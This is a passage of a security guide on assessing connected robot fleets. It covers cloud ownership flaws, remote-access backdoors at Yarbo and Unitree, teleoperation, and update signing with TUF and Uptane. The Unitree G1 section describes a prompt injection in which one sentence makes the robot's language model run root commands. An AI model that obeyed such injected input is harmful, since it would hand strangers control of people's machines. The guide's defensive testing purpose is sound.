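An ownership check is also harder to write for Pudu's robots than for a household vacuum. A restaurant robot may have to obey the staff on duty, the chain's head office, the distributor that maintains it and Pudu's support desk, and each needs different rights over a different group of robots. Developers can be tempted to accept any valid token and have the app hide the buttons a user shouldn't press, which doesn't stop someone with a token from sending requests without the app.

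### How Unitree's cloud gave strangers a way in

The flaws at DJI, SharkNinja and Pudu let one credential work on many robots. Weaknesses in Unitree's cloud instead let a stranger gain access to robots one at a time.

In *Skynet Starter Kit*, their December 2025 congress talk, Qu, Xu and Xiao described a takeover of the G1 that combined a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service with prompt injection, which means wording an input so that a model follows it as an instruction its designers never meant to allow. The G1 uses a large language model to turn spoken requests into actions, and the researchers found that one sentence, spoken or typed, could make the model run system commands with root access.

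The sentence alone would mainly be useful to attackers close enough to talk to the robot, but the cloud flaw removed the need to be nearby. According to the abstract, the two together gave the researchers full control of the robot's computer, live video from its camera and the use of its speaker.

A working ownership check would have stopped strangers from reaching the G1 remotely, but not a visitor standing in front of it. To stop the visitor, Unitree would have to prevent the language model from running system commands, or at least from running them as root. The assessor should treat a robot's voice or chat assistant as another source of commands and check what it has permission to do.

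heise's *39C3*, a report on the talk, adds that the password for remote access could often be worked out from the robot's serial number. A serial number is a poor secret. The G1's maker prints or transmits it for ordinary purposes, and in the DJI case a reviewer could read it out to a colleague. It can tell a server which robot someone wants, but it shouldn't count as proof that they may have it.

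The claim that the researchers could take over "any" connected G1 is an inference from how the cloud service worked. The abstract doesn't give the number of robots tested, and taking over strangers' robots to check would have been wrong and probably illegal. The inference is reasonable if all G1s used the same service with the same rules, but it is weaker evidence of reach than the DJI and SharkNinja counts, where thousands of devices appeared in the data.

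### A key for any account that asked

Laflamme's Bluetooth attack on the G1, published on August 27, 2026 as *UniBLEed*, relied on another failure in Unitree's cloud. Each G1 has a secret key that protects its Bluetooth set-up and the messages that start a live WebRTC session. The robot gives a copy of this key to any nearby Bluetooth device without pairing, but the copy is encrypted and only Unitree's cloud can decrypt it. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme calling this "the security boundary Unitree appears to have relied on".

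In normal use, the owner's phone app collects the package from the robot, sends it to the cloud and receives the key in return. The design would have been sound if the cloud had decrypted packages only for their owners, but it did so for any logged-in account, and anyone could create one for free. An attacker could therefore stand near someone else's G1, collect its package and have Unitree decrypt it.

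With the key, the attacker could pass the robot's Bluetooth login and change its Wi-Fi settings. A memory error in the program that handles those settings then gave root access. (UniPwn, an earlier Bluetooth attack on Unitree robots, didn't need the cloud at all, because, as IEEE Spectrum reported, the makers had built the encryption keys into the robots and a researcher had published them.)

A G1 taken over in this way could attack others within Bluetooth range, so the attack could in principle spread through a warehouse or laboratory without the attacker moving. Laflamme showed that one G1 can infect another, but he used only two robots in one room, which is little evidence of how far a chain of infections would get. The robots would have to be switched on, close together and running vulnerable software, and the memory error exploit would have to work reliably on each one.

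Unitree added the ownership check between July 1 and August 6, 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the flaw. It paid $5,000 for this flaw and a second way of gaining root. Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. According to The Hacker News, the check blocks the route Laflamme used to spread from one robot to another. An attacker now needs an account that Unitree has linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier.

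Both exceptions matter in practice. In a university laboratory, a dozen people may have used the account linked to the robot. A key that someone collected in June would still work in October unless Unitree had changed it. After a fault like this, a buyer should ask the vendor whether it has replaced the keys that strangers might have obtained, as well as fixed the fault.

### Running the test

The assessor needs at least two robots of the same make and two accounts, with one robot linked to each. The robots should use the same regional server at first, since a refusal between regions might only mean the two servers don't share data. Ideally, the assessor also has written permission from the vendor. The test doesn't require anyone else's robot, and the assessor should avoid anything that could affect one.

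It is better to start by requesting the second robot's exact topic than by using a wildcard. Both test the same ownership rule, but if the broker accepts a wildcard, the assessor immediately receives data from thousands of strangers' homes. The vendor can test wildcards itself on a server with no customers' robots connected.

Each trial has three parts. The assessor first uses the first robot's credential to make a request about that robot, which should work. If it doesn't, the request probably contains a mistake, and a refusal in the next part would prove nothing. The assessor then uses the same credential to make the same request about the second robot, and the server should refuse. Finally, the assessor swaps the robots' roles and repeats both requests, in case one robot has unusual permissions because it is a newer version or a developer model.

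The assessor should first request data from the second robot, then a harmless action, such as playing a sound. A legged robot should hang from a frame during these trials in case it moves. The assessor has to watch the second robot as well as the server's reply, because the server could return an error and still pass the command on, or report success when nothing happened.

Testers need to repeat this test for every credential and every route in the inventory. A typical robot might have a device certificate for the broker, an account token for the web service, a key for Bluetooth and a password for remote video. The vendor may check ownership for one of these and not another. Given DJI's serial-number lookup and Pudu's list of shops, it also makes sense to test how easily a caller can find robots to command, since an intruder who can't list them has to guess.

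The test should also cover any old versions of the web service that the vendor still runs for customers who haven't updated their apps, and the servers that the vendor's developers use for testing. Azdoufal found that he could reach DJI's pre-production server as well as its customer servers for the United States, Europe and China.

The assessor can also test a change of ownership by unlinking the second robot from its account, linking it to the first account, and checking whether the old account can still access the robot. If it can, anyone who has sold a robot can keep watching its new owner. Business customers should run the same test with an employee's account after removing that employee's rights, and with a session that was already open at the time.

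A failed test is much more conclusive than a passed one. If the first robot's certificate can command the second, the ownership check is missing or broken, and many other robots are probably exposed. If the server refuses every request, the result covers only those two robots and the credentials tried, on the day of the test. The Shark researcher suspected that only some certificates had excessive permissions, and a test of two vacuums whose certificates had narrow permissions would have found nothing wrong. The vendor can check more thoroughly by searching the permissions of every certificate it has issued, and a large buyer should ask for the result.

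### Repairing a whole fleet at once

A missing ownership check in the cloud exposes every robot that depends on the service. The vendor can fix it for all of them at once, usually without owners doing anything or knowing about it. Faults in the robots themselves take longer to fix. The Unitree cases include both kinds of fault.

| Fault | Where it was | What the repair required | Time from discovery or report |
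|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo, one token accepted for other vacuums | Cloud | Two updates to DJI's servers | About two weeks, by DJI's account |
| Shark, certificates with excessive permissions | Cloud | A change to the broker's rules | About four months |
| Pudu, no ownership check on robots | Cloud | A change to the web service | About two weeks |
| Unitree G1, keys released to any account | Cloud | An ownership check before release | About two months |
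| Unitree G1, memory error in Bluetooth set-up | Robot software | New firmware on every robot | More than three months |
| Unitree G1, handheld radio control | Robot hardware | A new generation of robots | No repair for existing robots |

In the last entry, from the congress talk, the researchers found that the G1's radio controller used no encryption and very weak authentication, and they took control of a robot through it. According to heise, Unitree replied that it could fix the flaw only in its next hardware generation. An attacker has to be within radio range, though, so the flaw threatens one robot or one room at a time. Even if it lasts for years, it can pose less risk to a whole fleet than a cloud fault that lasts two weeks.

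The times in the table also show that the technical work seldom took the longest. Pudu needed about two days once it had replied to BobDaHacker. SharkNinja had the report from March but didn't act until a week after the researcher went public. A buyer can use the purchase contract to set separate deadlines for answering a report and closing a cloud fault.

Owners cannot directly check a repair on someone else's servers. DJI believed it had finished its repair while some of its servers were still running the old rules, and an assessor who connected to an updated server would have reached the same conclusion. After a repair, the assessor should therefore repeat the two-robot test many times, on different days and in each region where the buyer has robots. Further tests at intervals are also worthwhile, because one careless change to the vendor's rules can bring the fault back without any visible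 change to the robot.

A stricter broker also does not remove the functions that made the fault dangerous. If SharkNinja changed only its cloud permissions, as the researcher suggested it could, hundreds of thousands of vacuums still have a feature that runs commands from the cloud as root. Other customers can no longer use that feature, but SharkNinja and anyone who gains control of its broker still can.

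## Judging remote maintenance and live remote control

An ownership check keeps strangers out of a robot but still lets in the vendor's support engineers and remote drivers. Vendors build this access on purpose, so its existence isn't a fault. The assessor has to judge how easily someone else could use it and whether one person could use it on many robots at once.

### What to ask about remote maintenance

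The assessor should ask who can connect and expect the vendor to list job roles, outside contractors and countries. If the vendor answers "authorised staff", that describes only a policy unless the system refuses everyone else.

The vendor should also need the owner's consent for every session, and it matters where that consent is enforced. If the vendor's server requests consent and then opens the connection, whoever controls the server can skip the request. But if the tunnel program on the robot stays off until the owner starts it, an intruder at the vendor's end has nothing to connect to, provided the intruder can't start the program some other way. The assessor can test this with a cooperative vendor by refusing consent and asking the vendor's engineer to try to connect.

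During a remote session, the robot should show that someone is connected, for example with a light or a message in the app. Afterwards, the owner should be able to see who connected, when, why and what they did. Anyone who connects with root access can erase a log on the robot, so the vendor needs a second copy elsewhere.

Finally, the assessor should ask whether one password opens every unit. In May 2026, Yarbo's yard robots failed on all four points.

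### How a stranger drove Yarbo's robots

A Yarbo is a 200-pound (90 kg) machine on tank treads that costs about $5,000 and can carry mower blades, a snowblower or other tools. Andreas Makris, who had helped find the Go1's hidden tunnel, discovered in spring 2026 that Yarbo's robots had one too. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026), an article for The Verge, describes what Makris, working from Germany, could do with the robots.

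Makris had a map of about 5,400 Yarbos in the United States and Europe, and was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. He took over one that was mowing a field in upstate New York and steered it with an on-screen joystick while Hollister watched through its camera. Makris could also retrieve owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations. Hollister checked some of this data in California. One robot was exactly where the map showed it, and two owners recognised their passwords.

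As with the DJI vacuums, 11,000 is the number of robots that Makris could track, and he drove only a few. But the evidence that one person could have commanded the rest is better here. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes a separate report by Markus Lassfolk of the security firm Truesec. Yarbo's phone app contained a broker credential shared by all users. Anyone who extracted it could read telemetry from the whole fleet, including serial numbers, and send commands to any robot whose serial number they knew. A short program could therefore have sent an order to every Yarbo online. CISA had received no reports of anyone attacking robots this way.

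The remote tunnel allowed even more control over the robots. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) describes a hidden login service that gave root access through the tunnel to anyone with the password, which was the same on all the robots.

Owners had no lasting way to shut the tunnel. If they changed the root password, the next software update changed it back. If they removed the tunnel program, the robot restored it, and a factory reset didn't help. Matt Petach, a retired network architect who owns a Yarbo, had put his on an isolated guest network. That may have protected the other devices in the house, but Makris could still drive the mower.

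Makris also said that a remote command could release the robot after someone had pressed its emergency stop button. Hollister doesn't report a test of this. An assessor should test it with the blades removed, since a person standing next to the machine may have no other way to stop it.

The demonstration that gave the article its title took place at Petach's house in California, with Petach's permission. Hollister lay on the ground while Makris, nearly 6,000 miles away, drove the robot towards him with its blades off, and in reverse so that the treads would reach him first. The robot climbed onto Hollister's chest and pinned him down until Makris backed it away. It did not stop on its own, although it might have behaved differently going forwards. Some retellings omit these precautions. One is the OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an AI-generated summary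 in which Makris "nearly" runs over an editor.

### Yarbo's promise to make the access optional

Makris first contacted Yarbo on April 12. The company's support staff described remote access as a safe feature that engineers used only to diagnose customers' problems. Yarbo also assured Makris that the robot remained "under your exclusive control". Makris published the findings on May 7, before Yarbo had fixed anything, arguing that the company wouldn't learn otherwise. Early publication exposed owners to copycats, but Yarbo responded quickly.

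On May 8, Yarbo's co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann confirmed the core findings and apologised. Yarbo had temporarily disabled the tunnels and reset the root passwords. It planned to keep remote access for "authorized internal company personnel", but they would need the user's authorisation, and Yarbo would gradually begin to log their sessions. Hollister (2026), in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower*, pointed out that Yarbo had previously claimed, falsely, that only authorised employees could connect.

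The next day, company spokespeople again defended the feature, saying that without it Yarbo would find it harder to resolve safety and service problems quickly. By May 11, Kohlmann had changed his position. *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* (Hollister, 2026) quotes him as promising "no remote backdoor unless the user decides to opt-in". A set-up script would remain on the robot but do nothing until the owner started it, and would then install a tunnel that lasted for one session.

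Yarbo has since reported progress on much of this. In an update online by May 18, Yarbo (2026) announced that it had retired the old root password, revoked the tunnel's shared credentials and disabled the server connections behind them. In a second update, online by June 10, it reported that each robot now had its own certificate for the broker, and that users could send commands only to robots they owned or had permission to use. The company declared the key improvements complete. Neither update mentions the optional installation or the promised record of who has connected.

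| Question | Yarbo's robots before May 2026 | What Yarbo has announced since |
|---|---|---|
| Who can connect? | Anyone with the shared credentials | Authorised staff only |
| Must the owner consent? | No, and the owner couldn't remove the access | Consent promised on May 8 and optional installation on May 11; neither reported as finished |
| Can the owner see and review sessions? | Not adequately, by Yarbo's own account | Visible sessions and an access history promised; not reported as finished |
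| Does one password open every unit? | Yes | Separate broker credentials in place; unique root passwords promised, with 1,000 robots updated by May 11 |

The old tunnel appears to be closed, but Yarbo hasn't shown that it kept its promise to make remote access optional. Outsiders will also find this harder to check because Yarbo doesn't plan to give owners the new root passwords. Withholding them is sensible protection against intruders, but it stops owners from looking for a tunnel program themselves. Hollister reported that Makris might be able to verify the changes. An assessor without root access can still record the robot's traffic, ask Yarbo for remote help and see whether a new connection appears before the owner has approved one.

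The set-up script also needs a closer look, because if a cloud command or software update can start it, whoever sends one can ignore the owner's choice.

Unique passwords can also be weak if someone can calculate them. Yarbo planned to derive each robot's password from its identity. If the calculation uses only the serial number, the fleet effectively still has a shared password. Including a well-protected secret could make the method safe, but anyone who stole the secret could calculate every robot's password. Independent random passwords would avoid both problems, although the vendor would have to protect the list.

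It is also unclear whether Yarbo has fixed the broker. NIST's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), a US government database entry from June 12, still describes Yarbo's cloud as failing to check which robots a user may access, and says that removing the shared credential from the app won't fix that. CISA, whose advisory appeared a day earlier, expected a May update to enforce the check. The descriptions may predate Yarbo's repair. The test with two robots and two accounts would show whether the repair works.

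Some owners were surprised that the access existed. In *What information does yarbo have access to?*, a thread on the company's forum, one customer called it "a little creepy" and asked what Yarbo could control. Others complained that the fixes were slow. In the replies to Yarbo's *Hotfix Update*, one pointed out that a week had passed since Kohlmann's statement without any word on whether the new remote diagnosis system was ready.

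### Remote staff who advise and remote staff who drive

Maintenance sessions are occasional, but some companies make teleoperation part of their normal service. When 1X announced its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said owners could schedule a 1X staff member to guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. The operator can see inside the home and move objects there, so the owner needs to know when someone is connected and how to end the session immediately.

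Robotaxi companies have given more detail about their remote staff, partly because a US senator asked for it. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) sent seven companies fourteen questions, including where the staff worked, how often they intervened and how long their signals took to arrive. Waymo's answers and information from Tesla show how much remote help can differ between companies.

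Waymo's remote staff advise the car but don't drive it. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the staff work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* adds that the car requests help when it needs it, makes the final decision and can reject the advice.

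Tesla lets its remote staff drive its cars below 10 miles per hour. The company says this can move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency services or Tesla's own staff to reach it (O'Kane, 2026, *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*).

In July 2025, a safety monitor in a Tesla robotaxi in Austin asked for help because the car wouldn't move forward. According to Electrek (2026), the remote driver accelerated, turned left and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a temporary construction barrier at 9 miles per hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. Electrek reported a third crash under remote driving, in Houston, in July.

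The three crashes show that a remote operator with legitimate access and good intentions can drive a car into an obstacle while someone else sits behind the wheel. Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its staff take over, so we can't tell from these crashes whether remote driving is more dangerous than leaving the car where it is. The speed limit probably reduced the damage. The assessor should ask whether the car enforces that limit or the operator is only required to obey it, since an intruder at the operator's desk would ignore a workplace rule.

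Senator Markey also warned that hostile actors who seized an overseas operations centre could gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (MLex, *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators*, 2026). But Axios reports that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas, and that its staff don't steer. If the cars can't accept steering commands from the centre, intruders could give bad advice to cars that asked for it but couldn't steer them. An assessor would need to confirm that limit in the cars' software and find out what other commands the centre can send.

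### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

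Such a queue can grow quickly. In an invented example, 70 people who each take a minute to answer a request can handle 70 requests a minute. On an ordinary day they could look almost idle, but if 300 cars request help in the same minute, the last one waits more than four minutes, even if no other requests arrive in the meantime.

Some of the stopped cars also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. More operators would therefore have shortened the queue but might not have cleared the street.

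Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in groups. It also began sending the whole fleet an update with more information about power cuts, so the cars could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Staff answering cars one at a time had fallen behind, but the company could still give a general order to park and change how every car behaves. Waymo doesn't say how long the cars took to obey or whether it sent the order to all of them at once, so the episode doesn't show how fast a fleet-wide command can work.

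### How many people it takes to steer a fleet

Steering 10,000 robots at the same time would take 10,000 operators if each robot needed a person's full attention. If one person could look after twenty robots, it would take 500, but each robot would get an average of only three minutes of attention per hour and have to operate on its own for the other 57. At Waymo's ratio, about 230 people would be enough, and each car would get less than a minute and a half per hour.

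| Order to 10,000 robots | Senders needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Steer live, one robot per person | 10,000 | Staff |
| Supervise, twenty robots per person | 500 | How well the robots work alone |
| Advise on request, at Waymo's ratio | About 230 | Requests that arrive together |
| Go to a place or start a task | 1 | The robot must know how to do it |
| Stop | 1 | The robot must be online |
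| Install an update | 1 | The robot must accept and install it |

A vendor that offers help around the clock needs even more staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping 10,000 desks occupied takes 42,000 people working 40 hours a week. An attacker might need the desks occupied for only an hour, but would still have to recruit thousands of people, any of whom might refuse or warn someone.

The staffing limit protects a fleet only against orders that need a person's continuous attention. An intruder who wants 10,000 mowers to leave their gardens doesn't have to drive each one if the mowers can accept a destination and navigate to it. But having more robots per operator doesn't help an attacker much with unusual movements. One person can supervise twenty robots because their software handles the ordinary work, and that software may be unable to carry out what an attacker wants, or may block it.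 The attacker would then have to steer those robots individually or change their software.

### What changes when the operators are AI systems

An AI operator is a model that receives a robot's camera pictures and sends back movement commands, as a human teleoperator does. Once a vendor has a model that does this well enough, it can run one copy for each robot instead of recruiting and training thousands of people. The number of robots it can operate this way then depends on how many processors it can afford. During a power cut, the vendor could start extra copies in minutes. But if every copy misunderstood the dark traffic lights in the same way, the extra copies would repeat the mistake on more robots.

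A vendor could also use AI for part of the job. If software handled the easy requests and passed one in ten to a person, the vendor might need only about 50 supervisors instead of the 500 in the example, assuming that the hard requests took no longer than the others. The remaining supervisors would know less about what the rest of the fleet was doing, and one instruction to the software could affect all 10,000 robots.

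AI operators can react faster than people, but their signals still take time to travel. Particle.news reports that Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad. If the car's pictures and the operator's reply each take 250 milliseconds, the car moves about 2.2 metres at 10 miles per hour, or 6.7 metres at 30, before it can respond, even if the operator decides instantly. This delay is a good reason to let remote staff advise a fast car instead of steering it.

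Better equipment may reduce the part of the delay that comes from the network, but distance sets a minimum. Light in optical fibre takes about 48 milliseconds to travel the 6,000 miles between Makris and the mower in California, or nearly 100 for the round trip. That delay is acceptable for a slow machine on treads, but a distant AI operator would still have to leave a legged robot's balance to its onboard software.

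Live control also uses far more bandwidth than a simple order. If each robot sends video at 2 megabits per second (a modest assumed rate), 10,000 robots send 20 gigabits per second, while a one-kilobyte stop order to the entire fleet totals 10 megabytes. A large cloud provider can receive that much video, and most home connections can carry one robot's share. But 200 robots in one warehouse would need 400 megabits per second of upload capacity, and many robots sharing a mobile-phone mast could overload it.

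An update falls in between. Sending a 500-megabyte update to 10,000 robots takes about 33 minutes at the same 20 gigabits per second, and the robots then need time to install it. Yarbo estimates that one robot takes about 30 minutes to update, but thousands can update simultaneously. If the update contains the AI operator, and the robot's computer is powerful enough to run it, the vendor no longer needs to stream video or wait for signals to cross the network.

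## Checking the update process

To find out who could alter a robot's software, the assessor follows an update from the developer's computer to the robot. The early steps happen inside the vendor's company, so the assessor has to rely on the vendor's answers about them. The assessor can test the later steps on a robot.

### The steps between the code and the robot

An update starts as source code, the text that developers (and increasingly AI systems) write. A build computer translates it into a file that the robot can run. The vendor signs the file, puts it on a server and chooses which robots should get it. Each of those robots downloads, verifies and installs the file, and may return to the earlier version if something goes wrong.

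| Step | Who could insert a change | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Write | A developer, someone using a developer's account, or the supplier of an outside component | Review by a second person |
| Build | Anyone who controls the build computer | An independent build that produces a different file |
| Sign | Anyone who can use the signing key | A log of signatures that doesn't match the approved releases |
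| Publish | Anyone who controls the download server | The robot's signature check |
| Choose recipients | Whoever operates the release system | A public list of releases, against which owners can compare what they received |
| Download | Someone on the network between server and robot | The robot's signature check |
| Verify | Someone who has already altered the robot's updater | A check by separate hardware when the robot starts |
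| Install | Any program with root access on the robot | Comparing the installed files with the signed release |
| Roll back | Someone who offers the robot an old version with known flaws | A version counter that only goes up |

A change inserted during the build is especially hard to find because it never appears in the source code that people review. The vendor then signs the altered file as usual, so it passes the robot's signature check, which confirms only that the vendor signed it. To catch this, two teams can build the same code on separate computers and compare the results, but the vendor must first set up its build so that the same code always produces the same file.

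A properly signed update can also undo an owner's changes. Yarbo's updates, for example, reset root passwords that owners had changed. The assessor should therefore compare the robot's settings, as well as its files, before and after an update.

### What a signature proves

Vendors often protect updates with a checksum, encryption or both, and neither proves who made the file.

A checksum is a short number calculated from the contents of a file. If part of the file changes during the download, the robot calculates a different number and rejects the file. This works well against accidental changes, but anyone can calculate a checksum, so someone who alters the file on purpose can attach a new one that matches.

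Encrypting an update file keeps people without the key from reading it. In the simplest kind of encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so every robot needs a copy to open its updates. Someone who extracts the key from one robot can encrypt their own package with it, and other robots with the same key will open that package normally.

In code signing, the vendor signs each update with a private key that never leaves its control, and the robot verifies the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who takes a robot apart finds only the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

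A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the exact file it covers. That person may have made a mistake, been deceived about the contents or stolen the key.

### Unitree's update packages

Unitree protected its updates with a checksum and shared-key encryption, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory based on work by Andreas Makris. The robot computes the decryption key from information in the package and secrets stored in its update program. Anyone who has those secrets can decrypt a genuine package, change the software inside and repackage it, and the robot's checks can't distinguish the result from a package made by Unitree.

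According to the advisory, the problem appears to affect all the company's current products. Someone who got an altered package onto a robot could permanently destroy it, add hidden functions or install a back door that survives later updates. Makris also published a tool for making such packages.

But the attacker still has to deliver the package. When AHA! published the advisory in late February 2026, there was no publicly documented way to get one into the update process without the owner's knowledge. GCVE's *Unitree UPK files Hard-Coded Key* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10 and classes it as a local attack that requires user action. So the flaw doesn't by itself let a stranger command a fleet.

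If an intruder takes over a server that distributes signed updates, the robots reject the intruder's file, provided the signing key is kept elsewhere. Unitree's robots, as the advisory describes them, would accept the file, so an intruder who controlled the company's update server could replace the software on the robots it serves without needing any other secret.

Unitree may have fixed this since, but there is no public sign of it. As of October 26, 2026, the GCVE entry listed no fixed version. Unitree's September firmware reportedly blocks Laflamme's Bluetooth attack, but that attack exploits a different flaw. AHA! didn't notify Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. Laflamme found the company very cooperative a few months later.

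AHA! suggests Unitree could switch to signatures. The company would have to send one last update in the old format, containing a new updater and a public key. Robots that missed this update would keep accepting anyone's packages. Signatures would also stop hobbyists from installing their own software, unless Unitree let owners add a key.

If an assessor changes one byte of a genuine update package and the robot rejects it, that doesn't prove the robot checks signatures, because it may have rejected the package only because the checksum was wrong. A proper test uses a package that has been altered, given a correct checksum and encrypted again, so that only a signature check would stop it. The assessor should run this test on a robot bought for the purpose, since a faulty package could ruin the machine.

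### Dividing the power to sign

A vendor that signs updates with a single key can lose control of its whole fleet if that key is stolen. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification, reduces this danger by dividing the signing work among several keys. Its development began in 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing Linux software.

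TUF has four main roles, each with its own keys. The targets role signs a list of genuine files, with the size and a cryptographic fingerprint of each. The snapshot role signs a record of which lists belong together, so an attacker can't combine parts of different releases. The timestamp role frequently signs a short-lived note that identifies the latest snapshot. If these notes stop arriving, the robot can recognise that someone may be withholding updates. The root role signs the list of each role's valid keys, which the vendor updates to replace a stolen key.

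The timestamp key has to be online, because a server signs with it automatically. Someone who stole it could hide new updates for a while but couldn't approve new software. The root keys should be offline, where an intruder on the vendor's network can't reach them.

Uptane adapts TUF to road vehicles, and its designers say it could also suit drones and other connected devices. Uptane's deployment guide suggests example thresholds of five signatures from eight keys for the root role and three from four for the targets role. Each root key can belong to a different administrator. A thief would have to obtain five root keys to sign, while the vendor could lose three and still sign.

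Requiring several keys helps only if they are kept in different places. The guide points out that requiring several online keys adds no security, because an intruder who takes over the server can use them all. Five keys on one manager's laptop would have the same weakness.

Carmakers also want to choose the software for each car individually, which requires an online key that can sign instructions at any time. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems forced them to choose between this flexibility and protection against hacking. Uptane provides both with two repositories.

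The Image repository contains the software and a signed list of all genuine files. People manage it with offline keys and might change it only every few weeks. The Director repository is an automated service with online keys. It looks up each vehicle and signs an instruction naming the software that vehicle should install. A vehicle that carries out the full check installs a file only if the file's details match in both repositories.

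| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | What still protects the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| One of four targets keys | Nothing with that key alone | The vehicle requires three signatures |
| The Director's online keys | Choose among genuine updates, including ones that don't work together | The Image repository hasn't approved the attacker's own software |
| The Image repository and enough of its keys | Approve malicious software | The Director doesn't tell any vehicle to install it |
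| Both repositories and enough keys for each | Install anything on any vehicle | Nothing in Uptane |

The second row has a weakness, because some small computers inside a vehicle are too slow for the full check and verify only the Director's signature. An attacker with the Director's key and access to the vehicle's internal network could install malicious software on those computers. A robot's joint controllers may be just as limited, so the assessor should ask which of the robot's computers check both repositories.

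Uptane also numbers its releases so that an attacker can't reinstall an old version with known flaws. This makes it harder to withdraw a bad update. The vehicle won't accept the previous version under its old number, so the vendor has to use its offline keys to approve that version again under a higher one. Uptane's guide recommends accepting this inconvenience.

An assessor can try two of these attacks without breaking any cryptography. The first is to offer the robot a genuine but outdated update, which it should reject. The second is to block the update server for several weeks and check whether the robot warns its owner. The Update Framework's *Security*, an overview of attacks on update systems, notes that a device under attack may be unable to update but should detect that it could be missing something.

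### When the vendor's own authority is misused

Uptane's designers assume that an attacker won't control both repositories. They also leave malware inside a trusted package and compromised build systems out of its scope. In either case, the vendor's staff may unknowingly sign a malicious file, and every robot will verify it successfully.

Requiring more signatures doesn't necessarily add scrutiny. Three employees may each sign a file because its fingerprint matches the one on the release form, though none of them has examined the software. If the build computer added something to the file, all three have approved it. The assessor should ask what each signer checks before signing, and whether any of them compares the file with a separately built copy.

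The framework also cannot stop a harmful update that the vendor's management orders or a government compels the company to send, because it was designed to carry out the vendor's decisions. If the people who hold the keys comply, the signatures are valid and the two repositories are consistent with each other.

This would change only if an outside party held part of the authority to approve updates. The Uptane standard allows more than two repositories, so a vendor could set up its robots to require approval from an additional repository run by an independent testing body. That would work only if the vendor couldn't use its own keys to remove the requirement. The requirement would also delay urgent repairs and let the testing body block them.

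Recovery from a serious theft of signing keys is slow. According to The Update Framework, if attackers have obtained enough root keys, it is safest to assume they have already taken over the affected machines. Uptane's guide recommends updating vehicles by hand after their main signing keys have been stolen, for example at a dealership, because a compromised computer may not install a remote repair properly. Many robot vendors have no dealerships, so their customers would have to send the machines back or wait for a technician.

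### Releasing an update in stages

A vendor can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a small share of its fleet first. With 100,000 robots, it might update 1 per cent on day 1, increase this to 10 per cent on day 3 and reach the whole fleet on day 8. If the update makes robots fail immediately and the vendor stops the release before day 3, the fault affects only 1,000 robots.

Faults that take longer to appear get further.

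| What the update does | First failure | Robots that have the update by then | Warning for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at once | Day 1 | 1,000 | The others never receive it |
| Fails four days after installation | Day 5 | 10,000 | Two days for the next 9,000 |
| Fails ten days after installation | Day 11 | 100,000 | Two days for the next 9,000, seven for the last 90,000 |
| Fails on day 40, whenever installed | Day 40 | 100,000 | None |

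When an update causes a fault some time after installation, the first robots to get it fail first, so the vendor can send a repair before the rest fail. A change that waits for a set date passes every stage without warning and then takes effect on the whole fleet at once, which makes it much more useful to an attacker.

The vendor can look for such changes by running a few test robots with their clocks set weeks ahead. But an attacker could choose a different trigger, such as a message from a server or arrival at a certain place. The test would miss that change, and someone would have to find it in the code.

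Rare faults can also pass the early stages. If an update disables one robot in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent among the first 1,000 robots and about 63 per cent among the first 10,000. The vendor could easily reach the full-fleet stage without seeing a failure, though the update would then disable only about ten robots.

A fault can lie dormant by accident. Microsoft explained a global outage of its Outlook email service in November 2026. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) attributes the outage to a software bug that had gone unnoticed for months, combined with reduced server capacity and a containment system that failed. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) also reports failures during the recovery. If an ordinary bug can stay hidden for months, a deliberate change could too.

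Releasing an update in stages also delays fixes. When the update repairs a flaw that attackers are already using, 90,000 robots in this example remain exposed until day 8. Vendors therefore often have a faster route for urgent changes, and the assessor should ask who can use it. If one administrator can update all robots at once, the stages protect against mistakes but would not stop that administrator from deliberately sending a harmful update.

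### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

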